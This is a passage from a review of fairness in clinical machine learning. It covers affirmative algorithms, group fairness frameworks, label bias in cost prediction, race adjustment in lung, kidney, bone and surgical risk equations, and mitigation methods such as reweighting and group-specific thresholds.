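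The score reflects which groups a model serves better, so a developer could raise it by making the model worse for the healthiest group. A model that is 75% accurate for the less healthy group and 70% accurate for the healthier one would score higher than a model with accuracies of 75% and 80%, although it serves neither group better. Schaekermann and Horn therefore want developers to accept a change only if no group does worse. This condition favors whatever arrangement is already in place. A hospital with no model could adopt any of the four in the table, but a hospital already using Model A could not switch to B, C or D, because richer patients would do worse.

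### Affirmative algorithms

The models in the table all serve richer patients better. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) instead defend "affirmative algorithms", which are trained on diverse data and perform better for a traditionally disadvantaged group.

In the United States, Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than white patients even when their X-rays show similar damage on the standard scale. That scale dates from the 1960s and was based on a white British population. Doctors have also undertreated Black patients' pain, partly because some falsely believe that Black people feel less pain. Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain directly from the X-rays, and it accounted for much more of the racial gap in pain than the standard scale did.

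Suppose the network is also more accurate for Black patients than for white patients, which Grote and Keeling acknowledge is speculative. The network would then be unfair by the usual fairness measures. But they point out that it only advises the clinician, whose diagnosis is what affects the patient's health. A patient has a complaint about fairness only if the final decisions are unfair. If clinicians make more mistakes with Black patients and the network makes fewer, the two together may serve both groups equally well. A hospital may therefore use the network if, and only if, the final decisions are fair.

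Grote and Keeling illustrate how this could work with a hypothetical clinician who is right about 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients, and an algorithm that is right about 90% of Black patients and 70% of white patients. The table applies these figures to 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are Black, matching the proportion of Black patients in the network's training data.

| Correct diagnoses | Black patients (of 200) | White patients (of 800) | All |
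|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 140 (70%) | 720 (90%) | 860 |
| Algorithm alone | 180 (90%) | 560 (70%) | 740 |
| The two combined as equals | 160 (80%) | 640 (80%) | 800 |
| Algorithm for Black patients, clinician for white patients | 180 (90%) | 720 (90%) | 900 |

Combining the two as equals makes the final decisions fair but less accurate overall. Compared with the clinician alone, 20 more Black patients get the right diagnosis and 80 more white patients get the wrong one. The 80% figure assumes a coin toss at every disagreement. Averaging the two sets of pain scores, as Grote and Keeling suggest, could do better or worse. Sending Black patients to a machine and white patients to a doctor is fair and more accurate, but Grote and Keeling reject it because it could be degrading and would give the doctor no reason to confront any prejudice.

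They prefer to have the clinician and the algorithm both assess every X-ray, with the clinician deferring to the algorithm when the clinician is unsure and the algorithm is confident. They expect this to reach 90% accuracy for both groups, provided that each party's confidence matches how often it is right. That condition is doubtful for Black patients, because a doctor who wrongly believes that they feel less pain may be quite sure of a wrong diagnosis. If the clinician is confident in half of the 60 wrong diagnoses among Black patients, those 30 will stay wrong, and accuracy for the group cannot exceed 85%.

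Grote and Keeling add safeguards. The algorithm could highlight the parts of the X-ray that influenced its output, so that clinicians learn from it, and clinicians would still diagnose some Black patients themselves under supervision. The hospital would have to state the algorithm's purpose, involve the people the algorithm affects, and watch for a gradual shift towards the cheaper split by race. It would also need evidence from field trials that patients do better, because more operations would do harm if the extra pain comes from stress or heavy work and not from the knee.

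### A framework for examining every gap

Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, disagree with Pot and colleagues and with Grote and Keeling. They hold that any performance gap deserves ethical scrutiny, even one that favours disadvantaged patients. They also distinguish between fair models and fair outcomes. Fair outcomes do not show that a model is fair, because staff may be compensating for a poor model. If the hospital later moves the model to a ward where staff do not compensate, outcomes there may be unfair.

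Their framework has five stages, which they illustrate with an alarm that warns of circulatory failure up to 12 hours ahead in a Swiss intensive care unit. In the first stage, developers look for possible sources of bias and list the groups that might be harmed. The Swiss data did not include ethnicity or income, so the team could not check for bias related to either. The team found a problem with the label, which counted blood pressure below a cut-off as one sign of failure. Doctors use drugs to keep the blood pressure of neurological patients higher than usual, so the same cut-off may not suit them.

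Second, developers choose a fairness measure that suits the task and compare each group with all other patients. The team chose sensitivity, because missing a circulatory failure can be fatal. They drew 100 random samples of the test patients, took the median sensitivity for each group and subtracted the median for everyone else.

Third, developers decide which gaps to correct, based on statistical significance, the size of the gap, the number of patients affected and the severity of the harm. They then choose whether to aim for the smallest gap between groups or the best result for the worst-served group, and how to reach that goal. Hoche and colleagues treat a minimum standard for every group as another reading of maximin, although the two can favour different models, as with B and D in the earlier example. They also say that a correction should not push the model below the standard of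 care. If fairness is impossible without doing so, the hospital should restrict the model to patients it serves well or not use it.

The alarm was less sensitive for men than for women. It would miss 23 more failures among 1,000 men than among 1,000 women with the same number of failures, a difference the team thought small enough to accept. They also accepted lower sensitivity for younger patients, who face less danger from a missed warning. But the alarm caught only 48% of failures in neurological patients. Recalibrating the scores and training separate models did not help, but raising the blood-pressure cut-off for these patients by 10 mmHg increased the share caught to 63%. Results for respiratory patients became slightly worse. Some of the gain may come from counting different events as failures rather than from better detection.

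The last two stages apply once the model is in use. The hospital records how its patients differ from those in the training data, then monitors each group's health outcomes and how staff respond to the model for that group. If one group does worse, developers retrain the model or the hospital retrains its staff.

The two positions are closer than they look. Grote and Keeling also want testing and monitoring, and Hoche and colleagues tolerated a gap that favoured women. But if final decisions were fair and the model was not, Grote and Keeling would accept the model, while Hoche and colleagues would still want developers to examine and justify the gap.

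### Whether clinicians make up for a model's gaps

According to Rajkomar and colleagues, clinicians who know that a model is weak for some patients might watch those patients more closely, but they might also trust the model too much or start to ignore it. The available evidence is, on balance, worrying. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies in which incorrect AI output led radiologists to wrong decisions about mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays. Grote and Keeling cite a skin cancer study in which novices relied too heavily on the software, while experts more often kept to their own diagnoses.

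These studies concern errors in general, but an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which Grote and Keeling also discuss, looked at race. It gave participants recruited online an algorithm's risk scores for criminal defendants. The participants tended to adjust the risk upwards for Black defendants and downwards for white ones, so human judgment added a racial gap. Grote and Keeling knew of no similar study in healthcare. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, covers 23 studies. Eighteen of them dealt with equity in some way, but the review found little formal testing of performance across groups.

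If clinicians rely too much on an affirmative algorithm, its accuracy gap will carry over into their decisions. Suppose the clinician in Grote and Keeling's example follows the algorithm in 80% of the cases where the two disagree. Final accuracy would be 86% for Black patients and 74% for white patients, reversing the original gap. By Grote and Keeling's condition, the hospital should not use the algorithm in this way.

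Hoche and colleagues also underestimate the risk of relying too much on the Swiss alarm. They consider this risk low because a false alarm is unlikely to endanger a patient. But nurses who trust the alarm may watch less closely while it is silent, and it still misses 37% of failures in neurological patients.

Grote and Keeling are right that final decisions matter most to patients. But a hospital can use their argument to justify an unequal model only after it has compared the final decisions for each group with and without the model. Until then, it is safer to examine the model's own gaps, as Hoche and colleagues recommend.

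### Who counts as worse off

Doctors often give priority to the sickest patients. *Addressing Bias in Clinical Algorithms to Advance Health Equity*, published by the American Federation of Teachers, cites the MELD liver score as an example. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, likewise apply Rawls's difference principle to the people in the worst medical condition. They argue that selecting patients at the same rate from every group can violate this principle when one group has much more disease, because it directs care away from those who need it most.

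They propose checking how a model ranks patients from different groups against each other. The measure uses pairs of patients in which the one from group a had an event, such as a heart attack, sooner than the one from group b. It is the share of these pairs in which the model gave the patient from group a the higher risk. A model can rank patients well within each group and still place everyone in one group too low, so they would lose priority when care is scarce.

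Others define disadvantage socially. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Equity in Oncology* quotes a definition of health equity as the absence of systematic disparities between groups with different levels of "underlying social advantage/disadvantage". The choice of definition changes who gets priority. Google's score favours people over 70 if their skin disease is worse, whatever the cause, whereas Pot and colleagues would first ask whether the cause was ageing or poor care. Maximin, applied to a model's performance, gives priority to the group the model serves worst, which may be neither poor nor historically excluded. In the Swiss unit, that group was neurological patients. *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning*, which proposes Rawls's principle as a limit on the pursuit of clinical usefulness, concedes that people will often disagree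 about who counts as worse off.

When clinicians choose between individual patients, the sickest have the strongest claim to priority because they stand to lose the most without care. Social disadvantage matters in these choices mainly when the usual measures understate how sick someone is, as the MELD score for liver disease does for women with poor kidney function. It matters more in decisions about whole populations, such as which diseases to study or where to install a model. According to the emergency medicine review, a model that performs equally well for every group can still worsen inequity if only well-funded academic hospitals have it.

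### The patient who loses out

Model C finds 13 more of the poorer patients than Model A does, but misses 15 more of the richer ones. Each of those 15 is sick and has done nothing to deserve a missed diagnosis, and some may be badly off in ways their address does not show. *Collaborative framework on responsible AI in LLM-driven CDSS for precision oncology* warns that deliberately distinguishing between groups can disadvantage individuals in this way.

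Iannessi, Beaumont and Bertrand (2021), in *Letter to the editor*, a response to Pot and colleagues, object to bringing equity into the design of algorithms. They regard it as a socio-political notion that could harm the tools' main purpose, patient care. Pot and Prainsack (2021), in *Reply to Letter to the Editor*, answer that medical data already reflect unequal access to resources, so designers need a view of equity even to decide whether a dataset is biased. This is a good reply to the idea that a design without equity would be neutral, but it does little to justify Model C to a richer patient whose disease the model missed.

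A hospital that can run two models can sometimes avoid making either group worse off. It could use Model A for richer patients and Model D for poorer ones, and find 169 of the 200 sick patients, more than any single model would. But it would need to know which group each patient belongs to, and clinicians would have to work with competing diagnostic standards, which Grote and Keeling warn could cause misdiagnoses. Using two models also doesn't solve the problem when beds or organs are scarce.

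In those cases the hospital owes the losing patient a reason. *Beyond Bias and Discrimination* (Tiribelli, 2023), which summarises a paper Tiribelli wrote with Benedetta Giovanola, treats an equal right to justification as part of fairness, alongside fair opportunity and concern for the least advantaged. Patients should be able to learn how an algorithm has treated them and contest the result. A hospital can fairly easily defend giving a bed to someone who was sicker, or whose records probably understated how sick they were. It would be much harder to tell a patient that someone equally sick got the bed because of the group that person belonged to.

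## Is a difference between groups a medical fact or a sign of injustice?

People who want equal results, accurate risks or priority for the disadvantaged all need to know how sick patients are, and they usually have to rely on records to find out. When the records show a difference between groups, a developer can keep it, correct it or ignore it. If a health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients, Black patients may need less care, or they may have more trouble getting it. If Black patients breathe out less air in a lung test, their lungs may be smaller but healthy, or years of polluted air may have damaged them. Until someone decides which explanation is right, nobody can tell whose illness a model has missed, whose risk it has got wrong or who is worse off.

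Developers face this decision when they choose a label, and again when they choose whether a model should use race as an input.

### When cost stands in for need

The best-known case is a commercial program that predicted healthcare costs as a proxy for need. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) names the maker as Optum and reports that health systems used the program for 100 million people. It used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs, procedures and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Hospitals used the scores to choose patients for a care-management scheme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and hospitals asked doctors to consider enrolling other patients above the 55th.

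*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with the scores an algorithm gave them. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe anaemia than white patients with the same score.

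The score's cost predictions were about right for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and more dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices.

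The usual fairness checks would have missed this because the score was calibrated within groups for the outcome it predicted. Comparing selection rates would have been even more misleading, because an auditor could have concluded that the program favoured Black patients. They made up about 12% of the records but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, which means that roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients qualified. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing clinical models before use, therefore recommends comparing predictions with a separate measure of clinical need.

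To estimate the size of the problem, Obermeyer and his co-authors simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase doesn't measure the effect of repairing the software, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model would have to predict.

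In a separate experiment on the effect of changing the label, the researchers trained three models in the same way on the same kind of data, again without race, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
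| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients would have accounted for somewhat less of the hospital's future spending and somewhat more of its patients' illness. All three labels are defensible, and a team that compared the models only on overall accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one.

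Doctors did not make up for the bad label. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random from those with the same score, and 26.9% if it had enrolled those with the worst predicted health at each score. This is useful evidence on whether clinicians compensate for a model's faults because it comes from real decisions.

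The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

That test used old records, and there is much less evidence about what has happened to patients since. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) still describes cost prediction as a common strategy, although it cites the 2019 study for this. In *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a June 2026 interview with Obermeyer, KFF was still asking how far the industry had come.

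Researchers have made more visible progress on finding bad labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a method called AEquity to the same choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. The method needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to identify the label that produced the least bias. A hospital could run this check before paying to collect a better label for everyone. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* notes that cost is a reliable, well-measured quantity, so an ordinary check of data quality would have passed it. Finding the problem required asking whether spending means the same thing for people with unequal access to care.

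Medical records can overstate a group's need for care as well as understate it. Paulus and Kent point out that doctors find more thyroid and breast cancers in affluent communities, partly because they look harder there. A model trained on those diagnoses could lead to even more screening for people who are already screened heavily.

Lung cancer screening raises a harder problem because the doubtful label may be accurate. Some models predict who will develop lung cancer, and another predicts how many years of life screening would add. Black men have the highest rate of lung cancer among men in the United States, but Black Americans also have a shorter life expectancy, which researchers attribute to factors such as income and where people live. A model of years gained may therefore give a Black patient a lower score because he is likely to die sooner of something else. That is relevant to a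 patient deciding whether to be scanned. But a hospital that used the same score to ration scans would give people less care because they were already worse off.

### Arguments for and against using race

Leaving race out of the cost-prediction software did not make it fair. Whether adding race would help depends on the label. If a model predicted cost from diagnoses alone, adding race would lower the scores of Black patients, who cost less at the same level of illness. If it predicted illness from past spending, adding race would probably raise their scores. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the Obermeyer case to study this interaction between inputs and biased labels.

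Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite a count of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. The main argument for including race is that it makes predictions more accurate, as in the diabetes models discussed earlier, because race is associated with exposures, income and access to care that the other inputs leave out.

Including race in a model can also compensate for poor data. In the colorectal cancer study by Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), family history was less reliably documented for Black participants. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people in each group have a family history of the disease, which raises their risk from 2% to 6%, and that the records show it for 18 of the white people but only 10 of the Black people. Among those with no recorded history, the average risk is then 2.1% for white people and 2.4% for Black people. A model without race has to give them all the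 same estimate, which is too low for the Black patients. A model with race can learn that Black patients with no recorded history are at higher risk than white patients with none. Taking better family histories would be a better remedy, but it would not help a hospital that has to screen people this year.

Opponents of race adjustment object that it treats race as a biological category and encourages doctors to do the same. Racial categories are also crude. And if a group is in worse health because society has treated it unjustly, the adjustment can define that worse health as normal for the group.

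The gain in accuracy may also matter less to patients than it seems. Coots and colleagues compared two models of diabetes risk, with and without race, on about 18,000 adults from the NHANES survey. The model without race was again badly miscalibrated, but both models gave 94% of people the same advice about screening. Those whose advice changed were mostly close to the threshold, where the test does little good or harm. Adding race increased the total benefit of screening by only 0.2%. That estimate is rough, because it assumes that a test costs everyone the same and that finding diabetes helps everyone equally. Still, it suggests that both sides have less at stake in this example than the calibration errors imply. A modest risk of stigma, which nobody has measured, could outweigh such a small benefit.

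### What counts as normal lungs

The dispute is sharpest over spirometry, a test in which the patient blows as hard as possible into a tube. The machine records the volume of air that comes out in the first second (FEV₁) and the total volume (FVC). Tall people blow out more air than short people without being healthier, so the raw volume is hard to interpret. Laboratories therefore use a reference equation to predict the volume for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. They report the patient's result as a percentage of that prediction or as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below it. By convention, the lower limit of normal is set so that 5% of healthy people fall below it.

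Black Americans have lower average lung volumes than white Americans of the same age, sex and height. Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician who defended slavery, was the first to report such a difference, and he called it a deficiency. In 1974 Rossiter and Weill, who had studied asbestos workers, proposed a fixed correction factor of 1.132 between the normal values of white and Black people. In 2005 the main American and European lung societies began to recommend race-specific equations, and in 2012 an international project, the Global Lung Function Initiative, published equations with separate predictions for white, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people.

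These equations make a Black patient's lower lung volume normal by definition. If the difference comes from pollution, dangerous work or poverty, doctors will overlook real damage. In 2022 the same project published GLI-Global, a single race-averaged equation that weights the four groups equally. The lung societies now recommend it for everyone.

Many people describe the new equation as neutral about why the groups differ. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that it can't be. They divide the gap between Black and white people into a part that would remain if both groups had the same exposures and a part that comes from harmful exposures. Any single prediction for both groups lies somewhere between the two race-specific ones, and its position implies how much of the gap counts as damage:

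implied share = (race-averaged prediction − Black prediction) ÷ (white prediction − Black prediction)

They estimated this share from the lung tests of 9,878 adults in NHANES by finding the value that best reproduced the GLI-Global z-scores. The estimate was 62% for Black adults and 39% for Asian adults. An earlier study of the same survey by Adibi and other colleagues had estimated that social and environmental conditions explain 26.3% of the gap for Black adults and 6.6% for Asian adults.

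Suppose that for a man of a certain age and height, the equation for white patients predicts an FEV₁ of 4.0 litres and the equation for Black patients predicts 3.4 litres. A Black patient of that age and height blows 2.9 litres.

| Share of the gap treated as damage | Predicted FEV₁ | Patient's result as a share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None (race-specific equation) | 3.40 litres | 85% |
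| 26% (the empirical estimate) | 3.56 litres | 82% |
| 62% (race-averaged equation) | 3.77 litres | 77% |
| All (white equation for everyone) | 4.00 litres | 73% |

If the clinic ordered further tests for everyone below 80%, this man would get them under the race-averaged equation but not under one that matched the empirical estimate.

The new equation does not necessarily overcorrect. The survey could attribute the gap only to conditions it recorded, so the 26% would leave out any other harm, perhaps from early childhood. But there is no better reason to treat 62% as the true figure, because it does not rest on evidence about exposures. It results from giving four groups equal weight, and different groups would have produced a different number. The groups are also doubtful, because investigators assigned a single race to all participants at some sites and the data for Black people came only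 from the United States.

### Why a race-free equation gives scores that differ by race

In most clinical models, the prediction itself is the score, whereas in spirometry the score is the patient's measured result compared with the prediction. Leaving out race therefore has the opposite of its usual effect in spirometry.

Suppose a Black man and a white man of the same age and height have results typical for their groups, 3.4 litres and 4.0 litres. The race-specific equations compare each man with his own group, so both score 100%. The race-averaged equation compares both with 3.77 litres, so the Black man scores 90% and the white man 106%. The difference between the groups therefore appears in the scores only when the equation leaves race out.

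Race-specific equations give scores that are independent of race, so about the same share of each group falls below any threshold. Race-averaged equations lack this property, but the evidence suggests that they come closer to sufficiency, meaning that people with the same score have the same outlook, whatever their race. Burney and Hooper found in 2012 that Black and white people with the same raw FVC had the same risk of death. Later studies found similar results for race-averaged scores, and the lung societies relied on those studies when they changed their advice. Because the groups differ in their outcomes, no score can have both properties. Fairness research had already shown this, but the societies did not cite it.

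These studies provide weaker support than they seem to. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested three equations on people who smoked or had lung problems: the race-specific one, the race-averaged one, and a deliberately unrealistic one that predicted the same FEV₁ for everyone, regardless of age, sex or height. They measured how often each equation would give a worse score to a person who died within ten years than to one who survived. The race-specific equation did so 60% of the time, the race-averaged one 64%, and the unrealistic one 79%. Older people blow out less air and die sooner, so a score that ignores age predicts death well but says little about whether someone's lungs are healthy for their age.

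Race could have the same effect on a smaller scale. If Black people die younger partly for reasons unrelated to their lungs, a lung score that is lower for Black people will predict death better for that reason alone. Better prediction of death therefore cannot show that an equation correctly estimates healthy lung function. The equation can't be checked directly either, because it estimates how a sick person's lungs would perform if they were healthy.

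### The clinic and the workplace

A low score on a lung test can lead to diagnosis and treatment in a clinic, but it can also keep someone from getting a job, because fire services and companies that employ commercial drivers may use the tests to screen applicants. The man who blows 2.9 litres gets earlier care under the race-averaged equation, but a fire service with the same 80% cut-off would turn him away.

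In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration required a race adjustment in its cotton dust rules to prevent discrimination against Black applicants. Critics now blame the same adjustment for missed disease in hospitals.

A lower score can help or harm patients, even within medicine. It can help a patient reach the transplant list or win disability payments, but it can also lead surgeons to decide that a patient with lung cancer is too frail for an operation.

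The three views of fairness lead to different choices of equation. Someone who wants equal shares of each group to pass or fail should choose the race-specific equations everywhere. Someone who wants a given score to mean the same prognosis in every group should choose the race-averaged one, at least for medical care. Someone who gives priority to disadvantaged people should switch between them, using the race-averaged equation where a low score brings help and the race-specific ones where it brings exclusion. Under that last policy, the same man would count as ill at the clinic and fit at work, which sounds inconsistent. The policy is easier to defend if the score is a rule for deciding who gets something than if it is meant to describe his lungs. An employer could avoid part of the problem by testing whether applicants can do the job.

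### Kidneys, bones and heart surgery

Researchers can check the answer for kidneys because they can measure directly how fast kidneys filter blood. Direct measurement is difficult, so doctors usually estimate the rate from creatinine, age, sex and, until recently, race. The older equations gave a Black patient a higher estimate, meaning healthier kidneys, than a white patient with the same creatinine level. Critics said this delayed diagnosis and kept Black patients off the transplant list. Many hospitals responded by giving everyone the estimate for white patients, which slightly increased diagnoses of kidney disease among Black adults.

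Coots and colleagues argue that removing race from the equation was a mistake. The equation had included race because its estimates would otherwise have been too low for Black patients, so dropping it made them look sicker than they probably were and may have led to wrong diagnoses. Researchers later replaced race with a better measurement, the blood level of cystatin C, and the estimates are now approximately calibrated without race. This is the most satisfactory outcome of any of these disputes, and it was possible because researchers could test the equations against direct measurements.

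It did not settle who should get a kidney. In 2021 the average wait in the United States was five years, and more than half of the people on the list could expect to die or drop off it before getting a transplant. Coots and colleagues argue that a policymaker who wants more transplants to go to Black patients should say so and change the allocation rule, because distorting the estimate would also affect diagnoses and drug treatment.

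The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations for heart risk also dropped race, replacing it with a measure of deprivation in the patient's zip code. Their developers report suitable calibration for Black people. A revised calculator for the chance of vaginal birth after a caesarean dropped race too, and was about as accurate overall as the old one. Its developers did not report accuracy for each racial group, so women in those groups cannot tell whether it became more accurate for them.

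Specialists in bone disease have not agreed on this question. The American version of FRAX, a calculator for the risk of breaking a bone, adjusts for race and ethnicity. *Racial and ethnic difference in the risk of fractures*, a meta-analysis of American studies, found that, compared with white people, the risk was 54% lower for Black people, 45% lower for Asian Americans and 34% lower for Hispanic people, though the Hispanic figure showed signs of publication bias.

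In 2024, *The American Society for Bone and Mineral Research Task Force* acknowledged such differences but found limited evidence for the race adjustments in FRAX and recommended a version without them. ASBMR (2024), the society that appointed the task force, explained that the American version of FRAX is based mainly on data from older white women and may obscure the risk in other groups. Kanis, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Race-specific FRAX models are evidence-based and support equitable care*, replied for the International Osteoporosis Foundation that removing race would itself discriminate against Black, Asian and Hispanic people.

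To illustrate their objection, suppose a white woman's risk is 20% and an otherwise similar Black woman's is 54% lower, about 9%. A race-free model fitted to equal numbers of both would give each about 15%. If treatment is worthwhile at a risk of 12% or more, the Black woman would take a drug she is better off without. The example assumes that the gap is just as large between women who share all their other risk factors, which the task force thought nobody had shown. Both sides could be right, because the average difference may be real even if the size of the adjustment is poorly supported. Kanis and colleagues also want newer data. The International Osteoporosis Foundation (2024) warns that the American ratios do not apply in other countries, which is hard to reconcile with a simple biological explanation.

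Heart and chest surgeons also kept race in their risk models. When a congressional committee asked about the models, the Society of Thoracic Surgeons (2020) said it shared the aim of giving all Americans the best possible care. According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, the society decided that removing race would reduce accuracy too much and be unfair to underserved patients.

Suppose Black patients die more often after a certain operation. A patient considering it needs to know the real risk, whatever the cause, but a regulator comparing hospitals needs to know why the risk is higher. If the extra deaths come from illness that patients already had, a model that leaves out race will make hospitals with many Black patients look worse than they are. If the deaths come from poor care, a model that includes race will count them as expected and so hide the poor care.

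### What causal evidence could settle

Some of these disputes can be settled without a causal explanation. Obermeyer and his co-authors could reject cost as a measure of need without establishing why Black patients cost less, because blood tests and diagnoses showed that these patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Direct measurements of kidney function allowed the same kind of check. Whenever researchers can observe what they want to predict, they can check the predictions against it for each group.

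Understanding causes is essential when the target is something nobody can observe, such as how healthy a patient's lungs would have been in cleaner air. Records alone cannot reveal this, so in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus also call for experiments and expert knowledge. They suggest sending health professionals two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. If the advice differs, the name caused the difference. They add that such experiments can underestimate discrimination because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

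The most useful evidence on lung function would come from following children of different groups from birth and carefully measuring their air quality, nutrition, housing and illness. If the gap between groups nearly disappeared among children with similar exposures, the case for using race-specific equations in clinics would fail. If most of the gap remained, clinics using the race-averaged equation would be overdiagnosing Black patients. Until that evidence exists, laboratories could report how a patient's result changes under different assumptions, as the table above does for the man who blows 2.9 litres.

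Sometimes a difference between groups arises from which patients are in the data. One American score for patients hospitalized with heart failure assigns Black patients a lower risk of death because fewer of the Black patients in its training data died. Coots and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been unusually well cared for, since patients who have already seen a cardiologist are more likely to be admitted to the cardiology ward, and fewer Black patients have seen one. If so, a hospital that serves poorer patients could use the score and underestimate the risk to Black patients who never had that care. Comparing patients with similar access to cardiologists would test this explanation. If it were confirmed, few people on any side would defend using the score at such a hospital.

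Even a complete explanation of what affects lung function would not determine which standard to compare patients against, or how much impairment a health system should treat. White people also lose lung capacity to smoke and pollution, so a reference based on their average treats some damage as normal. A stricter standard would compare everyone with people who had breathed clean air all their lives, and would classify many more people in every group as impaired.

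Paulus and Kent trace the remaining disagreement to two aims in American discrimination law. One is to stop decision-makers from treating individuals differently because of their race. The other is to reduce inequality between racial groups. Suppose research established that exactly 26% of the lung-function gap came from harmful exposures. Someone with the first aim might still object to any equation that uses a patient's race, however accurate. Someone with the second might keep the race-averaged equation even though it overstated the damage, arguing that Black patients have gone without diagnoses for long enough.

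## What happens when a model is corrected for fairness

When a developer concludes that a gap between groups reflects a fault in the model rather than a real medical difference, the next step is mitigation, which means changing the data, the training or the outputs to make the model fairer. A hospital can also leave the model alone and change the care around it. Any of these approaches can work, but in recent tests on real patients' records, many corrections widened the gap or made predictions worse.

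### Changing the data

Reweighting makes some patients in the training data count for more than others. Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, tried it on a model that predicts depression after childbirth, which clinicians would use to offer counselling or a social worker before symptoms start. Each patient's weight depends on her group and her outcome:

weight = expected share of patients with that group and outcome ÷ observed share

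The expected share is what the data would contain if depression were equally common in every group. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients are white, and that the records show depression in 70 of them and in 30 of the other 500. With equal rates, each group would have 50 patients with depression. Each white patient with depression therefore gets a weight of 50/70, or 0.71, and each non-white patient with depression gets 50/30, or 1.67. In training, a mistake about one of the 30 then counts more than twice as much as a mistake about one of the 70.

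The weights make sense if doctors have overlooked depression in non-white patients. If these patients really had less depression, the weights would lead the model to overestimate their risk. Weights also cannot restore missing diagnoses, because a depressed patient whom nobody diagnosed still counts as healthy. The hospital had recorded depression in 9.8% of its 2019 patients, but published estimates are about one in seven. The team therefore also tried weights based on the published rate.

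Liu and colleagues chose to remove race from the model, which gave the best combination of performance and fairness among the five corrections they tried. Reviewers from the health system had also doubted that clinicians would know how to act on race as a predictor. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same condition that found reweighting more effective.

Resampling similarly changes how many patients from each group the model learns from. Al Noman and colleagues drew equal numbers of intensive care patients from every combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance, and used this balanced sample to retrain the last layers of their mortality model. The smallest combination limits the size of such a sample, so balancing many groups this way means discarding most of the data. Retraining only the last layers makes this less of a problem, because the rest of the network has already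 been trained on all the patients.

### Adding a penalty during training

Training normally searches for the model with the smallest average prediction error. A developer can add a fairness penalty, so that training minimises

average prediction error + λ × R

Here R measures how far apart the groups are, and λ sets how much weight that distance gets. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) used this objective for models that predict outcomes such as whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. One simple version of R, meant to encourage equal sensitivity, uses only the patients who did return. It sums the squared differences between each group's average score and the average for all returning patients.

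Suppose the returning men have an average score of 0.30 and the returning women 0.20, with equal numbers of each. The overall average is 0.25, so R = 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. If λ is 10, the penalty adds 0.05 to the error, and training will make the predictions slightly worse to reduce the penalty. If λ is 0, there is no penalty and training produces the ordinary model.

A stricter alternative is a constraint, where the developer sets a limit on R and looks for the most accurate model within it. Both approaches require data on patients' groups during training, but staff don't have to enter anyone's race or sex afterwards unless the model also uses it as a feature.

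### Setting thresholds by group

The third kind of mitigation leaves the risk scores as they are and changes who gets flagged. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) includes it among 12 corrections for models that predict stroke within two years in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The developer uses patients held back from training to calculate each group's sensitivity and specificity at every possible threshold. A common rule is to choose the threshold with the highest Youden's index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1.

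Suppose that at a threshold of 10% the model has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 70% for white patients, which gives a Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.45. For Black patients, they are 85% and 50%, an index of 0.35. Raising the threshold for Black patients to 15% might change their figures to 76% and 68%, an index of 0.44. Error rates would then be similar for the two groups, but the model would flag a white patient with a predicted risk of 12% and not a Black patient with the same predicted risk.

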